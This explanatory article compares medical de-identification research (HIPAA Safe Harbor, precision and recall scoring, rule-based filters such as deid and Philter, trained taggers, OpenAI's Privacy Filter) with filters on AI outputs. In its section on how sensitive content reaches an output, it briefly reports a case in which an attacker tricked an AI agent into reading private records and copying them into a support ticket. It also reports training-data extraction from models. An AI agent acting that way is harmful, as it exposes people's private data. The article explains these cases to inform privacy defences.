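# What medical de-identification research shows about filtering sensitive AI outputs

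## What is medical de-identification, and how does it resemble filtering AI outputs?

Medical de-identification means removing or replacing details in a health record that could identify the patient. Hospitals do it so that researchers can study what doctors wrote without learning who the patients were. *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record* (Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues, 2010) cites a measurement of about 87 seconds per note when a person does the work by hand, with wide variation between notes. A large hospital has far too many notes to process this way. The same review found 18 publications since 1995 that described de-identification software.

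Here is an invented note of the kind such software reads:

> Margaret Oduya, 84, retired lighthouse keeper, saw Dr Feld on 12 March 2024. Record no. 4471902. Daughter Ruth (555-0148) reports two falls since February. Parkinson's disease, stable on levodopa. Lives alone in Cobb Harbor. Review in 6 weeks.

And here is the same note after a filter has gone through it:

> [PATIENT], 84, retired lighthouse keeper, saw [DOCTOR] on [DATE]. Record no. [ID]. Daughter [NAME] ([PHONE]) reports two falls since [DATE]. Parkinson's disease, stable on levodopa. Lives alone in [TOWN]. Review in 6 weeks.

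The filter has replaced eight spans (continuous stretches of text, such as a name or a date). It kept "Parkinson", which it could easily have removed because the word is also a surname, but which a researcher studying the disease needs. Some filters insert surrogates (realistic invented values) instead of labels, so Margaret Oduya might become Helen Marsh and the text would still read like an ordinary note.

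### What the US rules ask for

Most research on these filters takes its targets from US law, particularly the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The standard guide is *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which last reviewed the text in February 2025.

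The law defines protected health information, or PHI, as information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or that someone could reasonably use to do so. A name and number in a phone book are not PHI, HHS explains, but the name becomes PHI when it appears with the fact that the person attended a certain clinic. A health plan's report that the average age of its members is 45 is not PHI, because it doesn't identify anyone. People who build filters use the term more loosely. In their benchmarks, PHI means the identifying words that a filter should find.

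A hospital can meet the de-identification standard in two ways. One is Safe Harbor, a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier that the hospital must remove, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. Seven are assigned numbers: Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers, and the serial numbers of vehicles and devices. Five are contact details and internet addresses: telephone, fax, email, web and IP. The other six are names, places smaller than a state, dates more specific than a year, fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, full-face photographs, and any other unique number, characteristic or code.

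Under Safe Harbor, a hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. It may keep ages up to 89 but must group everyone older as 90 and above. It must remove initials and the last four digits of Social Security numbers. It may keep doctors' names and the year of a visit, so the filter in the example removed more than Safe Harbor requires.

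The same rules apply when an identifier appears in a sentence instead of a labelled field, but it is harder to recognize there. In a database, software can identify a surname from the column heading. In a note, "5/97" may be a date or a ratio. HHS gives two examples. If the free text mentions that the patient is Executive Vice President of the state university, the hospital must remove that detail. If the intake notes contain only the phrase "Newark, NJ", the hospital may leave it, because nobody can tell whether the patient lives in Newark or had a car accident there. A program needs some grasp of context to make these distinctions, so a word list is not enough.

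Safe Harbor's second condition is that the hospital must have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS gives the example of a patient who gave birth to an unusually large number of babies at once, when the hospital knows that the press covered the birth. Deleting the listed identifiers would not be enough in that case. But a hospital does not have actual knowledge about its own data just because it has read studies about re-identification, which means working out who a de-identified text is about.

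The other way is Expert Determination. Someone with suitable statistical training examines the data and who will receive it, and concludes that the risk of a recipient identifying a patient is "very small". The expert must document the methods and results. HHS requires no particular degree. It also sets no number for "very small", because the same data can be safe with one recipient and risky with another. Some experts put an expiry date on their findings, since computers improve and new public data appear. Experts can also make details less precise where Safe Harbor would delete them, such as by replacing an exact age with a five-year band.

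### Direct and indirect identifiers

Expert Determination exists because details like "retired lighthouse keeper" can help identify a patient. A direct identifier, such as a full name or record number, points to one person by itself, while an indirect identifier does so only in combination with others. Many people are 84 and many have Parkinson's disease, but a given state may have only one 84-year-old retired lighthouse keeper with the disease. The filter removed every direct identifier from the note but left that combination in place.

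HHS cites estimates that the combination of birth year, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents. With the full date of birth and all five digits, the figure rises above 50%. To name the person behind a unique record, an outsider also needs a source that lists names beside the same details, such as a voter register, and a way to match the two. HHS accepts that both de-identification methods leave some risk, and experiments are needed to measure how large it is in practice.

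The law also uses this distinction. *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, a federal regulation published in the eCFR, allows hospitals to share a "limited data set." The hospital must remove 16 kinds of "direct identifiers" but may keep towns, ZIP codes and full dates. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact anyone in the data, and may use the data only for research, public health or health care operations. The Privacy Rule still treats a limited data set as PHI, but it doesn't restrict what anyone does with data that pass Safe Harbor or Expert Determination, because those data are no longer PHI.

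That last step is specific to American law, which can exempt de-identified records from privacy rules. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) explain in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* that these records are still legally personal data in the UK and the EU. Only anonymised data, from which nobody is reasonably likely to identify a person, are exempt there.

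### How researchers score a filter

To test a filter, people first mark the identifiers by hand in a set of notes that the developers did not use to build it. These human markings are the gold standard. Researchers then run the filter on the notes and compare. Suppose the notes contain 40,000 words, of which the human annotators marked 1,000 as sensitive, and the filter produces these counts:

| | Sensitive words | Harmless words |
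|---|---|---|
| Filter marks them | 950 | 100 |
| Filter leaves them | 50 | 38,900 |

Suppose a set of medical notes contains 1,000 sensitive items, and a filter marks 1,050 items, of which 950 are truly sensitive. Recall is the share of sensitive items that the filter finds, here 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. Precision is the share of marked items that are truly sensitive, here 950 out of 1,050, or about 90.5%. Low recall means sensitive content remains after filtering (residual leakage). Low precision means the filter has removed harmless text (over-redaction), so the researcher loses information and a note may become useless.

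F1 combines the two in one figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 comes to about 92.7%. Because it is a harmonic mean, it is low whenever either precision or recall is low. A filter that marked every word would have perfect recall but a precision of 2.5%, and its F1 would be under 5%. Plain accuracy, the share of all words that the filter handles correctly, would be a poor guide, because sensitive words are so rare that a filter that did nothing would be 97.5% accurate on these notes.

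F1 has its own weakness because it treats both kinds of error alike. A second filter might find 900 of the sensitive words, miss 100 and wrongly mark only 50. It would leak twice as much as the first filter, but its F1 would be 92.3%, less than half a point lower. Anyone who cares mainly about patients' privacy should therefore look at recall before F1.

Even recall doesn't show how many documents contain a missed identifier. Ford and colleagues point out that researchers may count every missed identifier (which they call a "leak") or count the documents that contain at least one. At the same 95% recall, the 50 missed words in the table could leave leaks in 25% of 200 notes if each were in a different note, but in only 2.5% if all were in five notes.

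### What an output filter is

An output filter checks what an AI model has written, before or while the text reaches the user. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes a typical arrangement. A program called Guard passes the user's request to the model and the model's reply back to the user. If the reply fails a check, Guard can either send it back to the model for repair and check the new version before passing it on, or send the user a fixed message instead.

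Such checks cover more than personal details. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions), the forbidden outputs include disclosures of confidential information, harmful replies, and false claims about what the agent can do. The check runs just before the user sees the reply, so it can stop a bad reply even after an attacker has influenced the agent.

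Developers can also add earlier checks. A risk management update from the International AI Safety Report (2025) lists the user's input, the model's internal computations and its written reasoning as other points to monitor. When a check detects a problem, the developer may log it, flag it, change or remove the content, or refer it to a human. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates input and output filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. It recommends using them as one layer among several.

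Some of these tools do almost exactly what a hospital's filter does. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personally identifiable information (PII), the broader term for identifying details in any kind of text. In the non-medical example on its model card, Privacy Filter replaces a man's name, street address and phone number with labels and leaves every other word unchanged.

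AI output filters also make the same two kinds of error. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines a guard as sound if it blocks every forbidden output (no misses, in the table's terms) and as permissive if it passes every permitted one (no false alarms). A guard can easily have one of these properties by blocking everything or blocking nothing, but it is difficult to have both.

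### How sensitive content gets into an output

The most direct route is the prompt. A user pastes in a letter and asks for a summary, and the model repeats the name and date of birth. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, studied this route separately from the others. They put made-up personal details into prompts, under a policy that the model should not restate them, and counted a leak whenever one reappeared. They looked at the final answer and also at the reasoning trace, the working text that some models write before they answer. A filter that reads only the answer would miss whatever leaks in the trace. (Their "recall" for leakage is the share of sensitive words that the model gave away, so in those results a high figure is bad.)

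Many systems also add material the user never typed to the prompt, by searching a database or a set of documents before the model answers. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a survey of how AI systems expose personal data, describes a case in which an attacker tricked an agent with wide database access into reading private records and copying them into a support ticket. A filter on the chat window alone would not have checked the ticket, which was the output that exposed the records.

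Training data are a third source. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing* (2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who extracted gigabytes of training text, including personal details, from models in public use. Mireshghallah and Li think the danger from the first, general stage of training is overrated, because a model rarely repeats word for word what it has seen only a few times. They worry more about fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller and more specialised set of texts, and cite a finding that it typically raises memorisation from 0–5% to 60–75%. Both positions can be right, because a determined attacker can extract text that ordinary users would never come across. On this evidence, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes faces a greater privacy risk than one that uses a general model unchanged.

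Finally, the model may infer sensitive information that the input never states. Mireshghallah and Li describe models that derive a person's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation containing no direct identifiers. A filter that looks for copied strings would miss these inferences because they don't appear in the input. A model could draw similar inferences from the lighthouse keeper's note.

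Researchers have studied some of these routes much more than others. Mireshghallah and Li used a language model to sort 1,322 papers on AI privacy from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of incident they address. Of these papers, 48.4% addressed leakage of training data, 5.8% addressed inference of personal attributes, and 2.0% addressed leakage from prompts, retrieved documents and agents' tools. Another 43.6% addressed exposure through the companies that store users' chats, which no output filter can prevent.

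However sensitive content gets into an AI model's output, the output filter has much the same job as a hospital's de-identification filter. It has to find a small amount of sensitive content in free text and leave the rest intact. But a hospital works through existing records with a legal list of identifiers, while an output filter may face a user who is trying to get around it. Some of what AI developers want to withhold, such as instructions for making a weapon, is also not a detail that a filter can cut out of a sentence.

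## How do rule-based filters work, and what do they miss?

A rule-based filter finds identifiers with word lists, patterns and conditions that people have written. It does not learn from annotated examples. Most of the 18 systems that Meystre and colleagues reviewed in 2010 worked this way.

Later teams have tested and adapted the rule-based filter deid more than most others. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008) describes how the team built it at MIT. They released it for free through PhysioNet, a website for sharing medical data and software.

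### How deid processes a sentence

The program has four kinds of list. The first holds the names of the hospital's own patients and staff. The second holds other possible identifiers, such as hospitals, towns, and first names and surnames from the US Census. The third holds clue words such as "Mr.", "daughter" and "Street". The fourth holds harmless words, both ordinary English and medical. If a name is also a harmless word, deid removes it only when the neighbouring words suggest it is a name.

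Take an invented line from a nursing note:

> Daughter Ruth will visit 3/14, call her on 555-0148. Transferred from Cobb Harbor. SVR 950-1100.

By the published rules, deid would handle it like this:

1. It splits the line into words and looks for number patterns. "3/14" fits a date. "555-0148" fits a telephone number, and so does "950-1100", but deid keeps the latter because "SVR" (a measure of resistance in the blood vessels) comes just before it.
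2. It looks up the words. "Cobb Harbor" is on the list of nearby towns. "Ruth" is on the list of first names. "Will" is a first name too, but also an ordinary word, so it is ambiguous.
3. It checks the neighbours. "Daughter" confirms "Ruth". Unfortunately "Ruth" then counts as evidence that "will" is a name, so deid removes both.
4. It adds "Ruth" to a list of names for this patient and scans the note again. If tomorrow's note says only "Ruth upset", deid will remove the name without needing a clue word.
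5. It replaces names and places with labels. It moves each date by a random number of days, which stays the same throughout one patient's file, so a researcher can still tell how long the patient was in hospital.

The result is:

> Daughter [NAME] [NAME] visit [SHIFTED DATE], call her on [PHONE]. Transferred from [LOCATION]. SVR 950-1100.

On 2,434 nursing notes from intensive care, deid had a recall of 96.7% and a precision of 74.9%. A single clinician working by hand found 81% of the identifiers on average. But the developers had used those same notes to tune the program. On 1,836 new notes, they could only estimate recall, at 94.3%, because the reviewers marked what deid had missed and didn't count what it had found. Neamatullah and colleagues report that deid missed no patient names in either set. They still thought it probably wasn't accurate enough for publishing records openly, and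 shared its output only with researchers who signed an agreement.

Much of that performance came from the local lists. When the developers removed the names of the hospital's patients and staff and of nearby towns and hospitals, recall on the tuning notes fell from 96.7% to 83.4%. Of the 236 extra misses, 221 were places. For instance, staff wrote "GH" for General Hospital, which is hard to catch with a general pattern. Recall for the names of patients, relatives and clinicians stayed above 97%, because a title or a word like "son" usually comes before a name when it first appears.

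### Keeping only what is known to be safe

A block list removes only the terms it contains, so an identifier that no list or pattern covers will stay in the text. A safe list keeps the words it contains and removes everything else. Neamatullah and colleagues describe an early filter of this type by Jules Berman, which kept only medical terms and common function words. It replaced so many words with asterisks that Berman called the text hard to read. A later version kept any pair of adjacent words that appeared on a list of about 200,000 approved pairs. Its output was easier to read but still lost a lot of useful text.

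Philter, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), uses both kinds of list. *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)* (Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the filter first applies 133 patterns for safe phrases, such as drug doses, and 171 for identifiers, such as email addresses. An off-the-shelf statistical program then labels each word's part of speech, which separates "White fluid", where "white" is an adjective, from "John White", where it is part of a name. Philter marks a word for removal if it is on the list of names and has been labelled a proper noun. It then compares most of the remaining unmarked words with a safe list of about 195,000 entries. Finally, it replaces anything not marked safe with asterisks, so a misspelt surname is removed even though nobody wrote a rule for it.

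On 2,000 UCSF notes, Philter had a recall of 99.5%, compared with 85.1% for deid as downloaded. Philter missed only six words from patients' names, all from one patient whose six-part name appeared twice in a note. It removed three of the six parts each time.

The tradeoff was lower precision, at 78.3% for Philter compared with 90.6% for deid. Part of the difficulty is that 16,095 names in the US records are also common English or medical words. The developers took every name off the safe list, then put some words back because the filter was removing too much. They also deleted 855 words from the list of names, including "new", "knee" and "child". If a patient has one of those words as a surname, Philter has to catch it another way.

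### Searching for what the record already holds

A hospital already knows the names and addresses of most of its patients, so its filter can search for those directly. The Clinical Record Interactive Search (CRIS), a research database at a London mental health trust, does this. *Development and evaluation of a de-identification procedure for a case register* (Fernandes, Cloete and colleagues, 2013) describes how the program builds a small dictionary for each patient from the name, address, date of birth and contact fields in the record. In the paper's example, a fictitious patient named Joe Bloggs, born on 20 August 1987, gets entries for "20/08/1987", "20.8.87", "20th Aug 1987" and several other ways of writing the date. The program replaces any of these entries it finds in his notes with ZZZZZ, and replaces the details of relatives and other close contacts with QQQQQ.

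Because each dictionary is so small, few harmless words match it. CRIS removes the ordinary word "mark" only if the patient or a close contact is called Mark. In 500 notes, CRIS had 97.6% recall and 98.8% precision. Of its 89 misses, 63 were misspellings and 26 were details that staff had never entered in the fields, such as nicknames. CRIS would miss "Marik" typed for "Mark", or a date of birth with an accidental double slash. In a separate test on only 20 notes, recall was 88.5%, with no false alarms.

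The method also misses types of detail that its designers didn't expect. The evaluators found a prison telephone number, a prison reference number and a misspelt surname by reading 12 of one patient's notes in sequence. CRIS had no rule for prison details.

A filter that uses patients' recorded details also depends on how well the hospital keeps its records. At the London trust, staff must fill in a patient's first and last names, and 99.7% of patients have a valid date of birth on file. Norgeot and colleagues considered adding patients' names to Philter but decided against it. Their hospital's name lists contained drug names, and even after cleaning, the lists matched only 80% of the names in the notes. Many of the unmatched names were relatives' names or misspellings.

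### Why the rules fail

Ambiguous words mostly cause false alarms. The word deid wrongly removed most often was "MAE", a nurse's abbreviation for "moves all extremities" that is also a first name. The program normally left "MAE" alone, but removed it in "PERL, MAE" because "Perl" (short for a normal pupil reaction) could also be a name.

Misspellings cause both missed names and false alarms. A misspelt name may not match any list, while a misspelt ordinary word can look like an unfamiliar name, as when deid removed "hass", a slip for "has". Neamatullah and colleagues tried a spell-checker in an early version of deid, but it hardly improved recall and produced many more false alarms.

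Developers also have to anticipate every format, and Meystre and colleagues give the examples of a date written as "12.20.2001" and "Cal" for California. A pattern can also match too much. Tu, Klein-Geltink and colleagues adapted deid for Canadian family doctors in *De-identification of primary care electronic medical records free-text data in Ontario, Canada* (2010). They had to stop the program from treating "G2P1A1" as a postal code. The string is a standard summary of a woman's pregnancies, but it alternates letters and digits as a Canadian postal code does. The program also mistook "fitness to drive" for a street address.

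Institution names are particularly hard to filter because staff shorten them in many ways. Dalianis and Velupillai (2010), in *De-identifying Swedish clinical text*, found one Stockholm hospital written as "Karolinska Univ. Sjukh, Huddinge" and "Karolinska/Huddinge", among other forms. Newer tools still have this problem. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* reports recall of at least 92% for names, addresses and telephone numbers, but only about 61% for hospitals, though the test had only 52 hospital mentions.

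### What happened when deid moved

A filter that depends so much on local lists and habits should do worse in a new place, and the results for deid support this. The tests below counted somewhat different identifiers, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Where deid ran | Tested by | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing notes used to develop it | Neamatullah and colleagues | 96.7% | 74.9% |
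| The same notes, without local lists | Neamatullah and colleagues | 83.4% | 72.5% |
| San Francisco hospital notes | Norgeot and colleagues | 85.1% | 90.6% |
| Public benchmark of 514 US notes | Norgeot and colleagues | 69.8% | 89.5% |
| Ontario family practice, mostly unmodified | Tu and colleagues | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Stockholm hospital records, adapted to Swedish | Velupillai (2009), in *Swedish Health Data* | 56–76% | 3–9% |

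In Ontario, developers adapting a filter got the largest gain in recall by replacing its American towns, businesses and hospitals with local ones and adding Canadian number formats, which raised recall to 91.5%. Adding a register of more than 700,000 surnames brought no further improvement. The team then wrote a "do not remove" list of drugs, body parts and common clinical phrases. Precision rose from about 73% to 91%, but recall fell from about 93% to 88%. The team was also adding notes as it went, so the list may not explain all of the change. The filter did worse on two sets of notes from practices in other cities that had played no part in the tuning, with recall of 86.7% on one and 80.2% on the other.

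The Swedish attempt went much worse. Velupillai and three colleagues added Swedish date and phone number formats to deid, along with lists of names, streets and diseases, most of which they gathered automatically. When they ran it on 100 patient records, more than nine in ten of the items it marked were harmless. It did quite well on dates but marked far too much in almost every other category.

Velupillai and colleagues mainly blame the lists, which they had cleaned very little. Many Swedish names are also ordinary words, and shorter lists of names worked slightly better than longer ones. The team also had no list of the hospital's own patients and had done little to account for Swedish compound words and word endings. The documentation for deid did not explain how to balance one list against another.

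A French team had a similar experience. Translating deid's patterns was cumbersome and the results were poor, so the team wrote a new program for French using the same methods. The new program took about as much work and reached 83% recall and 92% precision, although the test covered only 23 texts. Velupillai also cites a separate filter for Swedish discharge letters that reached 89% recall and 97% precision. Dalianis and Velupillai class it as rule-based. Rules can evidently work in Swedish and French, but developers need to write them for the language from the start. The Stockholm group gave up on adapting deid. A trained tagger, which learns from annotated text, later reached an F1 of about 80% on the same 100 records, after the group had cleaned up the annotations.

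### Where rule-based filters stand in 2026

Most of these scores are more than a decade old, and rule-based tools no longer lead overall, but they can still do well on text their developers know. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) compared several filters on nursing notes containing 889 identifiers. With lists made for those notes, deid missed 24. A newer de-identifier from Stanford and Penn missed 35, and the best system in the test, which included a language model, missed 10.

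Philter did badly on the same notes, with 91.5% recall and only 6.7% precision, so about 14 of every 15 spans it removed were harmless. This is probably because nurses' notes are full of abbreviations and typing errors, and a safe-list filter removes any word that isn't on its list. On discharge summaries, which doctors write more carefully, Philter found more identifiers than either of the two new systems in the paper, but its precision was 23 to 27 points lower.

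Rules remain very good at finding numbers with a fixed format. In the 2008 study, deid found all 53 telephone numbers, with or without its local lists. But patterns used alone miss many identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that they reached 96.4% precision on children's cancer notes but only 57.4% recall.

Rules are also easy to inspect and correct. They give the same result each time for the same text, and a developer can trace a mistake to a particular list or pattern. When Philter missed half of the six-part name, its developers could see why and considered the problem almost trivial to fix. Tu and colleagues chose deid over a trained system partly because they regularly added new clinics. With deid, they could add a word or pattern and predict its effect, without annotating new notes and retraining.

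Rule-based filters usually run quickly, too. In 2008, deid could process about 10 megabytes of text an hour on one desktop computer, when a large US hospital produced about 22 megabytes a day. Philter processed 10,000 notes in under seven minutes on a 32-core machine. But long lists can slow a filter down. The Ontario version of deid took about 47 hours to process five years of records for 2,900 patients.

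## How do trained taggers work, and do they hold up on new text?

A trained tagger learns from annotated notes, so nobody has to write a rule for every form a name can take. It labels each token (a word or part of a word) as sensitive or not. Computer scientists call this sequence labelling, and they also use it to pick out people and companies in news stories.

### How a tagger labels a sentence

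Each label shows what kind of identifier a word belongs to and where in the identifier it falls. In a common scheme, B marks the beginning of a span, I the inside, E the end, S a span of a single word, and O a word outside any span. A sentence about the lighthouse keeper would look like this:

| Margaret | Oduya | saw | Dr | Feld | on | 12 | March | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-name | E-name | O | O | S-name | O | B-date | I-date | E-date |

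During training, the software compares the model's labels with the human ones and adjusts the model so that the right labels become more probable. The trained model then gives every word in a new text a probability for each possible label. Suppose it gives these to the first two words:

| | B-name | E-name | S-name | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret | 50% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Oduya | 0% | 40% | 15% | 45% |

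Taking the most probable label for each word separately would give B (begin) for "Margaret" and O (outside) for "Oduya", which marks the start of a name but not its end. A decoder avoids this by comparing whole paths of labels and ruling out the impossible ones. The simplest version multiplies the probabilities along each path. "Begin, end" scores 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, and "single, outside" scores 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. The first path scores higher, so the filter removes both words. The second would have left the surname in the note.

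With 33 possible labels per word, a ten-word sentence has about 1.5 quadrillion possible label sequences, too many to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm goes through the sentence from left to right and, at each word, keeps only the best sequence so far that ends in each label. That takes about 1,000 comparisons per word.

A developer can also adjust the decoder to favour recall or precision. If the model had given "Oduya" 30% for E and 55% for O, "single, outside" would have scored highest, at 0.22 to 0.15. If the developer then set the decoder to halve a path's score for every word it leaves unmarked, that path would drop to 0.11. The filter would remove the full name again, but it would also remove more harmless words elsewhere.

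Moore, Ranisau and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes* that it makes little difference to privacy whether a filter marks the parts of a name together or separately, as long as it marks them all.

### What the shared tasks found

Developers need annotated notes to train a tagger, but hospitals can't share notes until someone has de-identified them. In 2006 a US project called Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside (i2b2) avoided this problem by marking the identifiers in 889 hospital discharge summaries and replacing them with surrogates. Seven teams built systems with 669 of the summaries, and the organisers tested the systems on the other 220. The best had an F1 above 98%, as Uzuner, Luo and Szolovits report in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art in Automatic De-identification* (2007).

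The organisers deliberately made the names difficult. They created most of them by shuffling syllables, which produced names like "Valtawnprinceel Community Memorial Hospital", and they named some patients and doctors after diseases or medical tests. Word lists are little help with such names, and the only purely rule-based entry came last. The best entries were trained systems that used patterns, such as the format of a phone number, as extra evidence. Some of these systems scored whole sequences of labels and others classified each word separately, and the two approaches did about equally well.

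Places were the hardest category. The training notes contained only 144, and even the system that did best on places completely missed 38 of the 119 in the test notes.

Uzuner and colleagues doubted that the high scores would carry over to other hospitals. The notes almost always referred to patients with a title, as in "Mr. Smith" or "Ms. Jane Doe", and never as "Bill", so the taggers learned to rely heavily on titles. A similar program that the organisers had built did well on their own test data but sometimes made serious mistakes when people tried it on other examples.

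The 2014 task used a larger corpus of 1,304 records from 296 patients. *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records* reports that the corpus contained 28,867 identifiers and was split into 790 records for training and 514 for testing. The annotators also marked details that Safe Harbor allows hospitals to keep, such as ages under 90. The best F1 was 97.7%, according to Moore and colleagues.

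In 2016 a third task used 1,000 psychiatric notes, according to *OpenDeID Pipeline for Unstructured Electronic Health Record Text Notes*. Many established methods did worse on these notes, and Moore and colleagues attribute this to the change in the type of note. *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification* reports that the 2016 notes are no longer in circulation because of privacy concerns.

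### What happens in another hospital

Many published scores can't show whether a tagger will work at other institutions, because researchers often train and test on notes from only one, as Yang, Lyu and colleagues observed in *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes* (2019). Hartman, Howell and colleagues at Google wrote in *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* (2020) that uncertainty about performance on new data had limited the use of trained systems.

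Moore and colleagues tested this by running several filters on six sets of notes. One was a tagger trained on the 2014 i2b2 notes and based on RoBERTa, a transformer (a neural network that interprets each word in light of the words around it). The others included two rule-based programs, deid and PyDeID. The table shows the share of words in names that each filter found.

| Notes | RoBERTa tagger | PyDeID | deid |
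|---|---|---|---|
| i2b2 2014 test notes | 72.2% | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| i2b2 2006, with invented names | 62.5% | 47.2% | 38.8% |
| Boston nursing notes | 38.6% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Australian pathology reports | 81.7% | 85.6% | 70.0% |
| Toronto children's radiology reports | 14.2% | 56.5% | 49.6% |
| Hamilton, Ontario radiology reports | 63.1% | 93.3% | 67.9% |

In the nursing notes, the tagger found about 88 of the 228 words that were part of names, while each of the rule-based programs found about 221. Moore and colleagues suggest that the position of the names may explain why the tagger missed so many. Most names in the 2014 notes are at the top of the document, near other identifiers such as the record number, but names in the nursing notes and the Toronto reports can appear almost anywhere.

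The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tagger, because the developers of both rule-based programs had worked with notes from the same Boston hospital. PyDeID also removed so much harmless text from the nursing notes that its F1 for all identifiers was 31.4%, about half the tagger's 62.5%. The tagger did best on the invented names in the 2006 data, which no list would contain.

Another test of a RoBERTa tagger had a much better result. In *Examining the Generalizability of Pretrained De-identification Transformer Models on Narrative Nursing Notes* (2024), Chen, Bokhari and colleagues trained a tagger on the same 2014 corpus and ran it on 1,334 nursing notes from a medical center in the northeastern US. It found 99.7% of the names of patients and the people caring for them. It missed 57 of 3,336 identifiers, and 33 of the misses were ages, nearly all under 90. F1 fell from 97.8% on the i2b2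 test notes to 93.2% on the nursing notes, mainly because the tagger marked harmless clinical terms as identifiers.

The reviewers checked these notes with the tagger's output beside them, so they may have overlooked some of the identifiers it missed. Chen and colleagues also gave ClinicalBERT, a transformer pretrained on hospital notes, the same i2b2 training. It did worse on the new notes, with an F1 of 83.4%, and found only a third of the phone numbers.

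The difficulty of the Boston notes doesn't fully explain the 38.6% either. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* used part of the same collection to test a detector built around another RoBERTa tagger trained on the 2014 corpus. It found 87% of the identifiers. That figure covers dates as well as names and counts partly marked identifiers as found, but the gap is still large. The tagger that scored 38.6% had a recall for names of only 72.2% even on the kind of notes it was trained on. Its result therefore shows how badly one tagger can fail on new notes, but is a poor guide to how another will do.

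In *Revisiting De-Identification of Electronic Medical Records*, Liu, Li and Zhu compared three Chinese hospitals and found that a tagger with almost perfect results in one hospital did poorly in the others. But *Automatic de-identification of French electronic health records* reports that French taggers trained only on discharge summaries also did well on documents such as appointment notices and emergency room passes.

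Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, trained taggers on US discharge summaries and tested them on Canadian referral letters, then did the reverse. A tagger based on BERT, an older transformer, found 98% of the identifiers in both directions. One based on Qwen-7B, a larger language model, and trained on the Canadian letters found 90% of the identifiers in other letters from that set, but only 64% in the US summaries. The researchers had filled both sets with surrogate identifiers from the same software library, so the BERT result shows that a tagger can cope with a new style of document, but not necessarily with new kinds of names.

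### Clues and local examples

Taggers are much less reliable when the surrounding words don't show what a detail is. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* used discharge summaries that had blanks in place of identifiers, and filled the blanks with invented details. The Stanford and Penn tagger found 99.3% of the details where the wording showed what belonged in the blank, as "Dr." does, but only 40.7% of the 12,632 names in blanks with no such clue. The test is partly artificial, but the result fits the 2006 warning about reliance on titles.

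Training on local notes helps a lot. On the Australian pathology reports, the RoBERTa tagger from the US had an F1 of 78.6% for all identifiers. *OpenDeID Pipeline for Unstructured Electronic Health Record Text Notes* reports an F1 of about 97% for a tagger trained on Australian reports, although the two studies scored their results differently. A hospital may not need many examples. In *De-identification of clinical notes with pseudo-labeling using regular expression rules*, researchers trained a tagger mostly on radiology reports, and adding a small number of other notes significantly improved its results on notes from outside radiology.

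A hospital with no annotated notes can instead favour recall and accept more over-redaction. *Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling* describes a system not tailored to the 2006 i2b2 notes. It reached 98% recall on those notes, which would have been the best in the original contest, but its 62% precision would have been the worst.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

Privacy Filter is also a trained tagger. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explain in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) that OpenAI first trained a small language model to predict the next token, then replaced the part that predicts tokens with one that scores 33 labels. The labels are "outside" and the four position labels for each of eight kinds of detail. The eight kinds are names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such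 as passwords.

OpenAI also changed the model to use the words after a token as well as those before it. Privacy Filter labels the whole text in one pass, and a Viterbi decoder then picks the best sequence of labels. Users can adjust six decoder settings that make it more or less likely to start, continue or end a span. The model has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) but uses only 50 million of them for each token, so it can run on a laptop.

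On its main benchmark, a large set of synthetic texts in six European languages, Privacy Filter had 98.0% recall and 94.0% precision, or 96.8% precision after OpenAI corrected some of the labels. It did much worse on SPY, a synthetic set of medical consultations and legal questions, until de Bourcy and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples from that set:

| Share of SPY training data used | Recall | Precision |
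|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| 1% | 87.1% | 88.8% |
| 10% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 98.2% | 98.3% |

Part of this improvement came from learning a different definition of what to mark. SPY counts only details about the person asking the question, so it was an error when Privacy Filter marked someone else's name. SPY also contains unusual kinds of account number, which lowered recall. A developer can give a prompted language model a new definition as a written instruction, but has to retrain Privacy Filter to change what it looks for.

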